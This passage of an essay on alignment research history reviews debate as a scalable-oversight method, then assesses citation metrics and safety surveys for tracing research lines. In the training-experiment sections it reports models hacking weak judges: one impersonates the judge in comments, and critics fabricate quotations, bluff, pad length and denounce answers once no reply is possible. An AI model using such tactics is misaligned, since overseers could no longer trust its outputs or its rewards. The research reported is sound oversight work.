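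The ten-step example supports her, since Bob gives the same estimates whether one step is false or none. The protocol therefore protects the judge by making both arguments unprofitable or nearly so. Barnes hoped instead for a protocol that identifies arguments in which the debaters would easily find any flaw, as they could in the proof of a primality test but not in a list of possible factors. She also hoped that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought her human debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving had also left open how often stable arguments exist.

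Barnes thought the original definition of stability was strong because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The later definition admits such arguments but makes the reward smaller, and the revised paper thanks her for "good probing on the stability requirement". Barnes, who had raised the 2020 objection, thus helped test the new theory's central assumption, even though she did not accept that the theory had answered her objection.

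Theorists were still using these results in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the 2018 proposal, the account of the human debates and both later protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) depends more visibly on one of those protocols, doubly-efficient debate, from which it takes its setting of computations that call on outside judgements. It studies protocols in which a single prover must convince the judge without an opponent.

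## Debate in experiments, and whether it was restarted or continued

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, but nobody could test it with language models then because models before GPT-2 were too weak to debate, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019. In 2022, a group at New York University took up the subject with a different kind of question, and many later experiments kept some part of the group's design.

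### Stories the judge has not read

The New York researchers used multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the whole passage but the judge could not, to imitate an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues held debates of one or two turns between people, which did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

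Michael and colleagues tried again in 2023 and added a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, wrong half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. Judges saw the story only through quotations that the experts chose, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors under consultancy to experts obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) notes that debate helped only when skilled people argued, not when GPT-4 did.

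In 2024 Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They compared 23 configurations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Mixtral. One way they made debaters more persuasive was best-of-N sampling, in which a debater generated several speeches and a GPT-4 judge picked the best. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges chose the right answer more often. Human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

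The trend went the other way with a consultant, but the comparison was flawed. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, Julian Michael says that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of arguments whatever their merit, and half of all arguments defend the wrong answer, its accuracy is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50 per cent. This is no better than chance, so beating this baseline proves little.

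*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), led by Samuel Arnesen, corrected this by training a judge to give calibrated probabilities. The team also trained a Llama model to debate, using a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. According to Michael, debate was the only method with a significant positive result, with judges becoming more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

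All these studies are limited because a debater who has the text can win by quoting it, and the judge only has to read the quotation. But the supervisor of a much stronger AI system may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

### Judges who see everything

Results for debate are less favourable when the judge can read the same material as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and others, 2024) reported mixed findings in this setting, with the judge sometimes doing better by answering the question alone. A small replication with seven models found that debate had only a slight advantage over consultancy, and that more persuasive debaters no longer made judges more accurate.

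*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate against a cooperative alternative on 620 expert-level questions. Two strong models disagreed on each question, and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the precise point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

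The judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0 per cent after reading two independent explanations, 49.2 per cent after debate, and 19.6 per cent without help. One of the two proposed answers was always correct, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent. On average, then, the debates did not help the judges choose. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, slightly more than disagreement resolution, though a judge would have to know which model was better.

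The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed little to the winning method. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and concede that a dishonest model would defeat both methods in similar ways. Their result therefore concerns honest models that correct each other's mistakes, whereas the 2018 proposal was meant to give models an incentive to be honest. Jiang and colleagues also did not train any models.

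In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic is useful. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the first model chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. The table shows gains in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

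| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

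In one successful case, the task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the minimum is 2n − 1, which a star reaches because the whole tree counts n and each of its n − 1 leaves counts 1. For n = 3 the minimum is 5, so the program wrongly accepted s = 3. The judge had approved the program when working alone, but it changed its verdict once the critic's example gave it only a tiny case to trace.

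Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs and did no training, and one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions. Letting the debaters reply to each other added nothing beyond the critic's first message. A LessWrong commenter on *when does debate help a weak judge* wrote that the set-up "doesn't sound like adversarial debate", and the authors agreed, since the critic was free to endorse the answer.

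Weak AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares the two and draws the conclusion in its title. If that is right, the failure of debate with a small model as judge is only limited evidence that it would fail with human judges.

### Training debaters to win

The 2018 proposal was a training method, so its success depends on how debaters behave after many games. Training can produce an honest system even when the judge is right only 60 per cent of the time, if the errors average out. It can also fail with a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time, if the debaters learn to cause the kinds of errors the judge still makes. Studies that only measure a judge's accuracy on models not trained to debate can't distinguish these cases.

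Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described an early programme that trained debaters by self-play. The programme used the QuALITY dataset and told debaters which answer to defend, as Arnesen's team later did. In 2026, two teams instead let a model propose its own answer and rewarded it for convincing a judge.

Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a smaller Llama model judged. The proposals became more accurate, and with this weak judge they ended up better than when the model trained without a critic. The critic also learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In the longer version of the game, it agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.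 A proposer still did better with its best attempt than with a worse one, which may be why the proposals kept improving.

The first published curves came from a single random seed. According to Kenton and colleagues, the starting model had also largely mastered the problems, which they think is why Wells's team limited how long the model could reason.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems and a stronger model. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its reward by exploiting a judge's errors instead of improving its work. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.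 The researchers compared this with training Alice without Bob and, as an upper reference, with training her using a program that checked her answers against the correct ones.

Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her answers contained such comments, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Peak accuracy was similar in all conditions, at 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent with automatic checking. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between no debate and automatic checking, or about 45 per cent. The stable accuracy matters more than the extra points, because on a task with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

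The success required a strict limit on the length of Bob's speeches. In early runs without one, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every game, because the judge favoured length. The team capped his speeches at 50 to 150 words. It thinks hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff and fabricate quotations. Letting Alice rebut him helped, though her rebuttals became aggressive too.

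Mathematics is also an awkward test of debate, because the judge decides only whether the final answer is right, and a critic can find a real mistake in the reasoning without showing that the answer is wrong. Elasky's team had the same problem in pilot debates, where models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

Whether training the critic helps at all is still unclear. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by drawing many solutions and many criticisms of each, then selecting among them. If J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in answer a after criticism c, an ideal proposer solves

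max over a of min over c of J(a, c),

so it picks the answer that best survives its strongest criticism. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.9 without criticism, and 0.8 or 0.2 after one of two criticisms. A right answer scores 0.7 without criticism, and 0.65 or 0.6 after one. Without a critic the proposer picks the wrong answer. With a random criticism the averages are 0.5 and 0.625, so it picks the right one, and choosing the worst criticism each time leads to the same choice.

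In one study of 28 questions in programming, logic and formal proof, adding a critic generally raised accuracy, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference. The question set was small, and the critic was optimised by selecting among sampled outputs, which is a weaker pressure than training. Kenton's team found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn along with the model it criticises. The two findings conflict, and neither team has tested the other's set-up.

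### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first complete attempt to train models with the 2025 protocol, in which a prover divides a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. They used the QuALITY dataset, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in each role and a stronger commercial model to judge the simplest claims. They trained the estimator on its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, and rewarded the prover for exposing wrong estimates and reaching correct answers.

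Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely changed from the model it started from. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half even though it had the passage.

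Guan and Hou say their result does not refute the protocol, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence does not establish this mismatch. The prover may have barely changed because its incentives were wrong or because it was too weak to write a sensible subclaim, and they themselves list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes. The estimator's training also departed from the theory, in which the estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to handle.

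### How much of this tests the 2018 proposal

The table shows which experiments shared two features of the game Irving and colleagues proposed: debaters choose their own answers, and training changes the debaters.

| Experiment | Judge | Debater chooses its answer | Training changes the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish (2022) | People | No | No |
| Michael (2023) | People | No | No |
| Anthropic | Trained model | No | Yes |
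| Khan (2024) | Models and people | No | No |
| Kenton and Siegel (2024) | Models | Mostly no | No |
| Arnesen (2024) | Trained model | No | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models | At first, then fixed | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | Models | Yes | No, selection only |
| Wells (2026) | Models | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Guan and Hou | Models | No | Hardly |

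Only Wells's team and Kenton's 2026 team had both. Most of the others studied debate as an aid to a judge, often with sides assigned in advance. This is reasonable, since a method that never helps a judge is unlikely to train anyone well. But assigning sides forces one debater to defend a falsehood, which the original game does not. Assigning sides also affects how well models argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect in its title, and Jiang's team notes that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for a wrong answer.

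None of the twelve seems to have set out to provoke obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving blamed such neglect on follow-up experiments that were too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained human judges who engage deeply, and to require very reliable verdicts instead of a statistically significant lead over a baseline. She argued that researchers need many debates to show a small lead, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

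A rough calculation supports her. At the usual statistical standards, it takes about 1,500 debates under each condition to show that a method raises accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent, but only 29 correct verdicts in a row to reject the hypothesis that a judge is right at most 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. With only 29 debates to run, a team could spend days on each.

One of Arcadia's programming questions happens to approximate the problem. A proposed program used a search method that works only if costs first fall and then rise. Its critic identified this as the weak point but could not find an input on which the program failed. It tried a case that the program handled correctly, and could then only assert that the program would fail on some other case. Optimising the critic on this question reduced accuracy. The resemblance is limited because anyone can run a program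 on test cases, and the proposer had not built its solution to hide the flaw. Still, a deliberate test would need questions of this sort.

### Two branches, six tests

The table shows the results of the six tests of descent for work on debate since 2022, separately for theory and experiments. The earlier work used for comparison is the 2018 proposal and OpenAI's research up to 2020.

| Test | Theory | Experiments |
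|---|---|---|
| Same people | Irving throughout, with later comments from Barnes | Mostly new teams |
| Same problem | Yes | In aim, but most ask whether debate helps a judge choose |
| Same mechanism | Yes, a zero-sum game that narrows to one claim | Two sides and a judge, mostly without narrowing or training |
| Earlier results used | Yes, including cross-examination and the 2020 analysis | The basic idea, but few findings from before 2021 |
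| Open obstacles taken up | Yes, obfuscated arguments | The quality of judges, but not obfuscated arguments |
| Length of the break | About three years | About two years |

The theoretical branch paused for longer, but it has stronger links to the earlier work and is a continuation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the 2025 protocol around the problem that Barnes and Christiano had described. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from that obfuscated-arguments problem and the partial solution of 2025. It presents another protocol with worst-case guarantees for a stricter standard, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The paper depends on the earlier results for both its problem and its point of comparison.

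The first evidence for continuity is the experiments' stated lineage. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the research agenda behind several of them, Sam Bowman calls the agenda a "fork" of older ideas, above all the 2018 paper, and names Barnes among the people whose related work it draws on. The experiments therefore did not rediscover debate. The weakness of early language models also explains part of the delay.

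The branches also share some people and ideas. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of the 2025 protocol, also co-wrote both Google DeepMind studies. Jacob Pfau, who commented on that protocol, co-wrote Arcadia's study and supervised Wells's project. That project used a proposer and a critic partly because the prover and estimator have unequal roles. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests panels of judges, which Irving and the UK AI Security Institute had suggested.

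The case for a restart is that the fork dropped most of the earlier findings, including OpenAI's reasons for replacing free-form debates with narrowing rounds and cross-examination. Anthropic deliberately returned to a single transcript without a tree of claims, and asked the judge to evaluate all of it. It expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous effort to resolve and that others might become impossible. Irving also thinks the OpenAI team's high standard for judges distinguished its experiments from some later ones.

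Some of the omissions may have hurt the later work. When Wells's critic agreed with a solution and then denounced it, the team considered simultaneous final statements and penalties for spurious criticism. OpenAI's cross-examination had already addressed a similar problem, in which debaters changed their position between turns. Guan and Hou misstate the 2018 result about PSPACE as one about debaters with limited computing power, which is the case in which obfuscated arguments arise.

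The experimental branch therefore began as a restart. Its founders took the idea and the name from the earlier work, but their experiments from 2022 to 2024 would have been much the same without the human debates of 2019. Researchers within the branch, however, soon built on one another's work. Guan and Hou used the same reading questions as Parrish, later teams adopted and corrected Michael's consultancy baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper behind the experiments on code and logic, extends software that Arnesen wrote.

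The training experiments of 2026 have moved back towards the 2018 proposal, and Kenton's is a fair, if narrow, test of it. Fully continuing that work would also mean addressing the obstacle from 2020. Pfau has suggested starting with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

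## What citation records can and cannot show

Someone has to read a paper to find out whether it depends on an earlier one. That is manageable for a dozen experiments on debate, but *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong, counts 3,813 AI safety preprints in 2025 alone. Citation databases record which papers refer to which, so they might be a faster way to find abandoned, continued and restarted research lines.

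### Three invented lines

Suppose three research lines each begin with a founding paper in year 0. The table gives invented counts of how many new papers cite each founding paper each year.

| Line | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Continued | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Restarted | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

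In the dropped line, citations peak early and then decline, and the citing papers attract few citations of their own. In the continued line, new papers also cite recent work, so a reader can follow the references from year 6 back to year 0 in short steps. The restarted line has a gap, and papers written after it cite the founding paper directly and skip the work of years 1 and 2.

A fall in citations alone is weak evidence that researchers have abandoned a line. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, estimate that nearly 90 per cent of papers have already dropped sharply from their best year for citations. Researchers may stop citing a paper because they now cite its successors, so the founding papers of a thriving line and an abandoned one can have the same citation counts. The two lines differ in whether the papers that cited the founding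 paper led to further work.

### The sleeping-beauty coefficient

The founding paper of the restarted line is a sleeping beauty, which people ignored for years and then suddenly cited often. Ke and his co-authors measure how closely a paper fits this description. Let cₜ be its citations in year t after publication, and let m be the year with the most. A straight line from the count in year 0 to the count in year m has the height

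ℓₜ = c₀ + t · (cₘ − c₀)/m.

The beauty coefficient adds up how far the actual counts fall below this line, relative to the counts themselves:

B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t from 0 to m.

In the restarted research line, the count peaks at 12 in year 6, so the straight line rises by 2 a year. Years 0, 1 and 6 contribute nothing to B. Years 2 to 5 contribute (4 − 1)/1 = 3, (6 − 0)/1 = 6, (8 − 0)/1 = 8 and (10 − 1)/1 = 9, so B = 26. The gap is widest in year 5, so that is the awakening year.

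The continued line's citations follow the straight line B compares them with, so it scores 0. The dropped line also scores 0, because its citations peak in year 1 and B is calculated only from the years up to the peak. B can therefore be used to pick out candidates for a restart, but not to distinguish a line that grew steadily from one that was dropped.

A few citations can change B a great deal. If three papers had cited the restarted line's founding paper in each of years 2 to 5, B would be 16/3, or about 5.3, instead of 26, even if those papers only mentioned it in their introductions without using it.

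Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of B values across more than 22 million papers, so no particular value marks a sleeping beauty. One physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. Researchers who set fixed thresholds find few cases. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identifies 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited in their first five years, and only 52 of them averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. Such a threshold misses papers that had a few early citations or gained attention gradually.

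Recent papers have also had less time to be rediscovered. Many of the papers that Ke's team identified became influential more than 50 years after publication, so a low B for an alignment paper is little evidence that people will never return to it.

### The disruption index

The beauty coefficient uses only the citations to one paper. The disruption index, or CD index, also uses the citations to that paper's references, so it can help show whether later authors skip work from the middle of a research line. According to *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024), Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to measure technological change.

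For a given paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. In the form given by *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), the index is

CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper's disruption index ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when later papers cite the paper without the earlier work it cites, which is taken as a sign of disruption, and low when they cite both.

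Suppose a paper M, from the middle of a research line, cites only the founding paper F. The table gives hypothetical citations from ten later papers on the same problem.

| What later authors do | Cite only M (i) | Cite both (j) | Cite only F (k) | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build on F and M together | 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Treat M as the new starting point | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Go back to F and skip M | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

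If nobody cites either paper, as in a dropped line, the index has no value.

The sign of the index doesn't separate continuation from restart, since authors who build on M can produce a negative or positive score. A score of 0 doesn't identify a restart either, because five papers that cite only M and five that cite both also give 0, though all ten cite M. The share of papers that skip M, k/(i + j + k), is more useful. It is 0.8 when authors go back to F and 0.1 in the other two rows.

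*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes another problem, which is that k grows faster than i + j as reference lists get longer, pushing the index towards 0. If i = 6, j = 2 and k = 2, the index is 0.4. If k rises to 32 because many more authors list F as background, the index falls to 0.1, even though citations of M have not changed. Self-citation also lowers the index by raising j, which matters for a line with few authors, like the theory of debate.

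### Main path analysis

Main path analysis is a method for finding the principal chain of citations through a network. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, describe one of its most popular versions. An analyst takes the oldest and the newest paper and finds every route between them that follows citations forward in time. Each link's score is the number of these routes that pass through it. If two routes lead to the start of a link and two lead on from its end, the link scores 2 × 2 = 4. The main path is the route whose links have the highest total score.

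The main path should run through the intermediate papers in a continued line and jump from the founding paper to the revival in a restarted one, but a single passing citation can prevent that jump. Suppose M cites the founding paper F, N cites M, and years later a revival paper R starts again from F. If R also cites N in a list of related work, there are two routes from F to R. The direct route has one link with a score of 1, and the route through M and N has three such links, for a total of 3. The main path follows the higher total, so it runs through M and N even though R used nothing from them.

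Price and Evans tested the method on more than twenty real networks and found that the main path and the path with the most links worked about equally well. They think any single path is too narrow, because many papers outside it are about as important, so they recommend selecting a larger group of papers.

*Referenced Publication Year Spectroscopy (RPYS) and Algorithmic Historiography* (2016) explains that one can expect a main path in a self-contained field, which takes little from others. Alignment research is hardly self-contained. For instance, the KL penalty came to language models from control theory, so a network of only alignment papers would omit its origin.

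A paper's place on the main path of a citation network doesn't show that its result is sound. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) analysed a network whose main path included a retracted paper. Other papers on the path cited it 16 times, including 13 times after its retraction.

### Citing a result and using it

These methods all give an essential citation the same weight as a passing mention. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) separates citations that are essential for understanding a paper's contribution from those that only place it in context. *SemanticCite* (2025) sorts citations into six functions. Background citations supply context, while extension citations show that the new work builds on, improves or adapts the cited work. Extension citations are the clearest evidence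 of dependence, but method citations, which credit a dataset or algorithm the new work uses, can also be evidence of it.

Although Kusum's theorems depend on the earlier work on reflective oracles and the 2024 paper on heuristic estimators only compares its approach with logical induction, each counts as one citation.

Studies of citation function don't give a single figure for the share of citations that extend the cited work. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research published between 2006 and 2018, notes that every study introduces its own classification. It suggests that a few general categories, such as background, methodological and perfunctory, would make the results easier to compare.

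Authors can also misdescribe what they cite. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed co-authorship and explained why they had not used citations. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites their paper as a study of citation patterns that found "high degrees of citation homophily", meaning that each community mostly cites itself. A citation database would record the same link if the later paper had reanalysed their data.

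A citation can make a rediscovery look like a continuation. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that AI researchers circulate preprints long before conference deadlines. If two groups have the same idea, the slower one will probably see the other's preprint before publishing and cite it. In a field that relies on journals, the same two papers might look like independent discoveries.

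A citation does not show that anyone checked the result. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one person coded ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none of them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 27.8 per cent.

### Maps of the alignment literature

Several groups have mapped alignment research, but few used citations. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), Toner and Acharya used a map from their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that groups scientific papers by their citation links. They searched it for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, then narrowed 42 candidate clusters to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, including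 many unrelated to safety.

The study's three areas include none of the four lines examined here, so it can't show whether those lines continued. It does show how unstable such maps can be. In August 2021, before Toner and Acharya published, a major update regrouped the papers. The clusters they had described no longer existed in their earlier form, although each had a fairly similar successor. On a map like this, a line can seem to split or disappear because the software redrew the cluster boundaries.

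Other researchers considered citations and chose to map co-authorship instead. Roytburg and Miller filtered 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 down to 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of these communities. They considered citations noisy and an imperfect sign of how people receive an idea. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of 200 papers by 1,815 authors, also maps co-authorship, having found no convincing way to weight citations by age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. Co-authorship is easier to interpret, but newcomers can take up a dropped line without ever having written with its founders, so co-authorship would miss much of the continuity that matters here.

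*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) groups works by their text rather than by either kind of link. It covers 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Work on foundations appears mostly in the posts, so a map made only from papers would underrepresent agent foundations in particular.

None of these studies gives yearly citation counts for the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, the paper on relative reachability or *Logical Induction*. The preprint server's record for the debate proposal has no counts either, only links to services such as Google Scholar. Without yearly counts, there is no basis for matching these papers to the invented lines.

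A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* said that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Besides side effects, that paper covered reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and changes in the data a system receives after training, so the total doesn't show how many of the citing papers concern side effects or use an impact measure.

### Posts, private work and new names

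Much alignment research is missing from databases of papers. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published up to 2019, and noted that many interesting ideas appear only in preprints, blogs and comments. They thought this made "reinventing more likely" but didn't test the claim.

Missing works can reverse a conclusion about whether a research line was restarted or continued. An index of preprints and conference papers, without forum posts, would lack the account of OpenAI's human debates and the 2020 update. It would show a gap of about five years in the theory of debate, followed by new protocols that cite the 2018 proposal directly. The theory would therefore look restarted, although it was a continuation. The early experiments on debate, which did begin as a restart, would look much the same. The index would also lack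 the founding report on ELK.

Authors do cite informal work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites several forum posts, with their web addresses, alongside the 2018 debate paper. An analyst could recover these links by collecting reference lists directly, but would have to get links between posts from the forums. The forum page for the proposal by Irving and colleagues lists posts from 2019 to 2023 that link back to it. One is about running a workshop on hostile disagreements, so an analyst would have to check forum links in context, just as with citations.

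Private work, such as MIRI's unpublished results, leaves no citation links. Juric and colleagues suggested that decisions not to publish might help explain why they found so few papers on reward hacking and interrupting AI systems safely.

A change of name can also make a research line look abandoned or newer than it is, mainly in studies that search by keyword. *A genealogy of AI safety* records no event under "reward modeling" after 2017, but preprints on RLHF and related methods, which grew out of reward modeling, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Agent foundations barely appears in its preprint counts before 2024 because the label is newer than the work. Citations can connect work under different names if authors still cite the older papers, but authors may stop citing them once an idea is familiar.

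### Counts in a growing field

Growth in the field can make a neglected paper look popular. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 351 safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. If 5 per cent of the 2021 papers cited an old result but only 1 per cent of the 2025 papers did, its yearly citations would still rise from about 18 to 38. An analyst looking only at the totals would see a revival, although the share of papers citing the result had fallen by four-fifths.

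Growth in the field alone can also make a paper look like a mild sleeping beauty. A paper cited by 1 per cent of the field's papers each year would have a beauty coefficient of about 3.5 over this period, even though interest in it never changed. Dividing citations by the number of papers in the field removes this effect, but the result depends on which papers are counted in the field. The history's author found that wider search terms had caused much of the apparent growth in the counts for individual topics, and trusts only the combined count, which includes each paper once.

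## The argument from abandoned lines to non-cumulative progress

Citation records can't settle whether alignment research builds on itself, so people who doubt it usually argue from examples. They name research lines that flourished for a few years and then lost their researchers, and infer that the whole field works this way. The inference needs four premises:

1. Alignment researchers dropped several prominent research lines.
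2. Later work did not use the results of those lines.
3. In a cumulative field, this would rarely happen.
4. The dropped lines are typical of the field.

The conclusion is that the field's progress is largely non-cumulative. It follows only with some probability, because even a cumulative field could have an unlucky decade.

### How many lines researchers have dropped

The fullest record of live research lines is an annual survey of AI safety that first appeared in 2023 and now has its own website, Shallow Review. Gavin, who co-wrote the 2023 edition, had entered the field about five years earlier and reports that the live agendas "changed completely" in that time. The survey defines an agenda as a group of works with similar methods, similar aims or the same circle of leaders and collaborators. An agenda is therefore close to a research line but depends more on who does the work.

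If Gavin is right, turnover was very fast. A field that began with 20 agendas and lost 45 per cent of those remaining each year would have about one left after five years (20 × 0.55⁵ ≈ 1). He allows an exception for goals as broad as "ontology identification", working out the concepts an AI system uses to represent the world. Turnover therefore depends on how finely one divides the field.

Later editions record much smaller losses. The next one, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024), started from the 2023 list, with about an hour spent on each entry. It set aside at least two agendas that had no public output in 2024 and moved at least five entries known to be inactive to a "Graveyard".

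*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists at least three organisations without public output and at least two inactive agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers covered about 70 agendas and checked with people from most of the inactive ones for work they might have missed. Two inactive agendas against 70 active ones is a loss of about 3 per cent a year, and including the three organisations raises it to about 7 per cent. Even at the higher rate, about 70 per cent of agendas would still be active after five years.

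One reason for the gap is that the Graveyard lists institutions as well as ideas. Four of the five Graveyard entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* are institutes, teams or laboratories. One is David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the same review lists his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. Another is MIRI's agent foundations team, and the review notes that some of its members continue elsewhere.

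In the comments, a reader disputed a third entry, for earlier teams at OpenAI. OpenAI's Superalignment team had wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, and in 2023 Gavin estimated that about 30 people worked on it. The reader thought the review should say that the team itself had gone, not just its name, since its leaders had left. A reviewer replied that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

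Agendas also change their names. The table follows some entries from the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition, matching them by their descriptions.

| Entry in 2023 | Closest entry in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI safety |
| Open Agency Architecture | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| Provably safe systems | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| ARC Theory | Heuristic explanations |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
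| Cyborgism | None |
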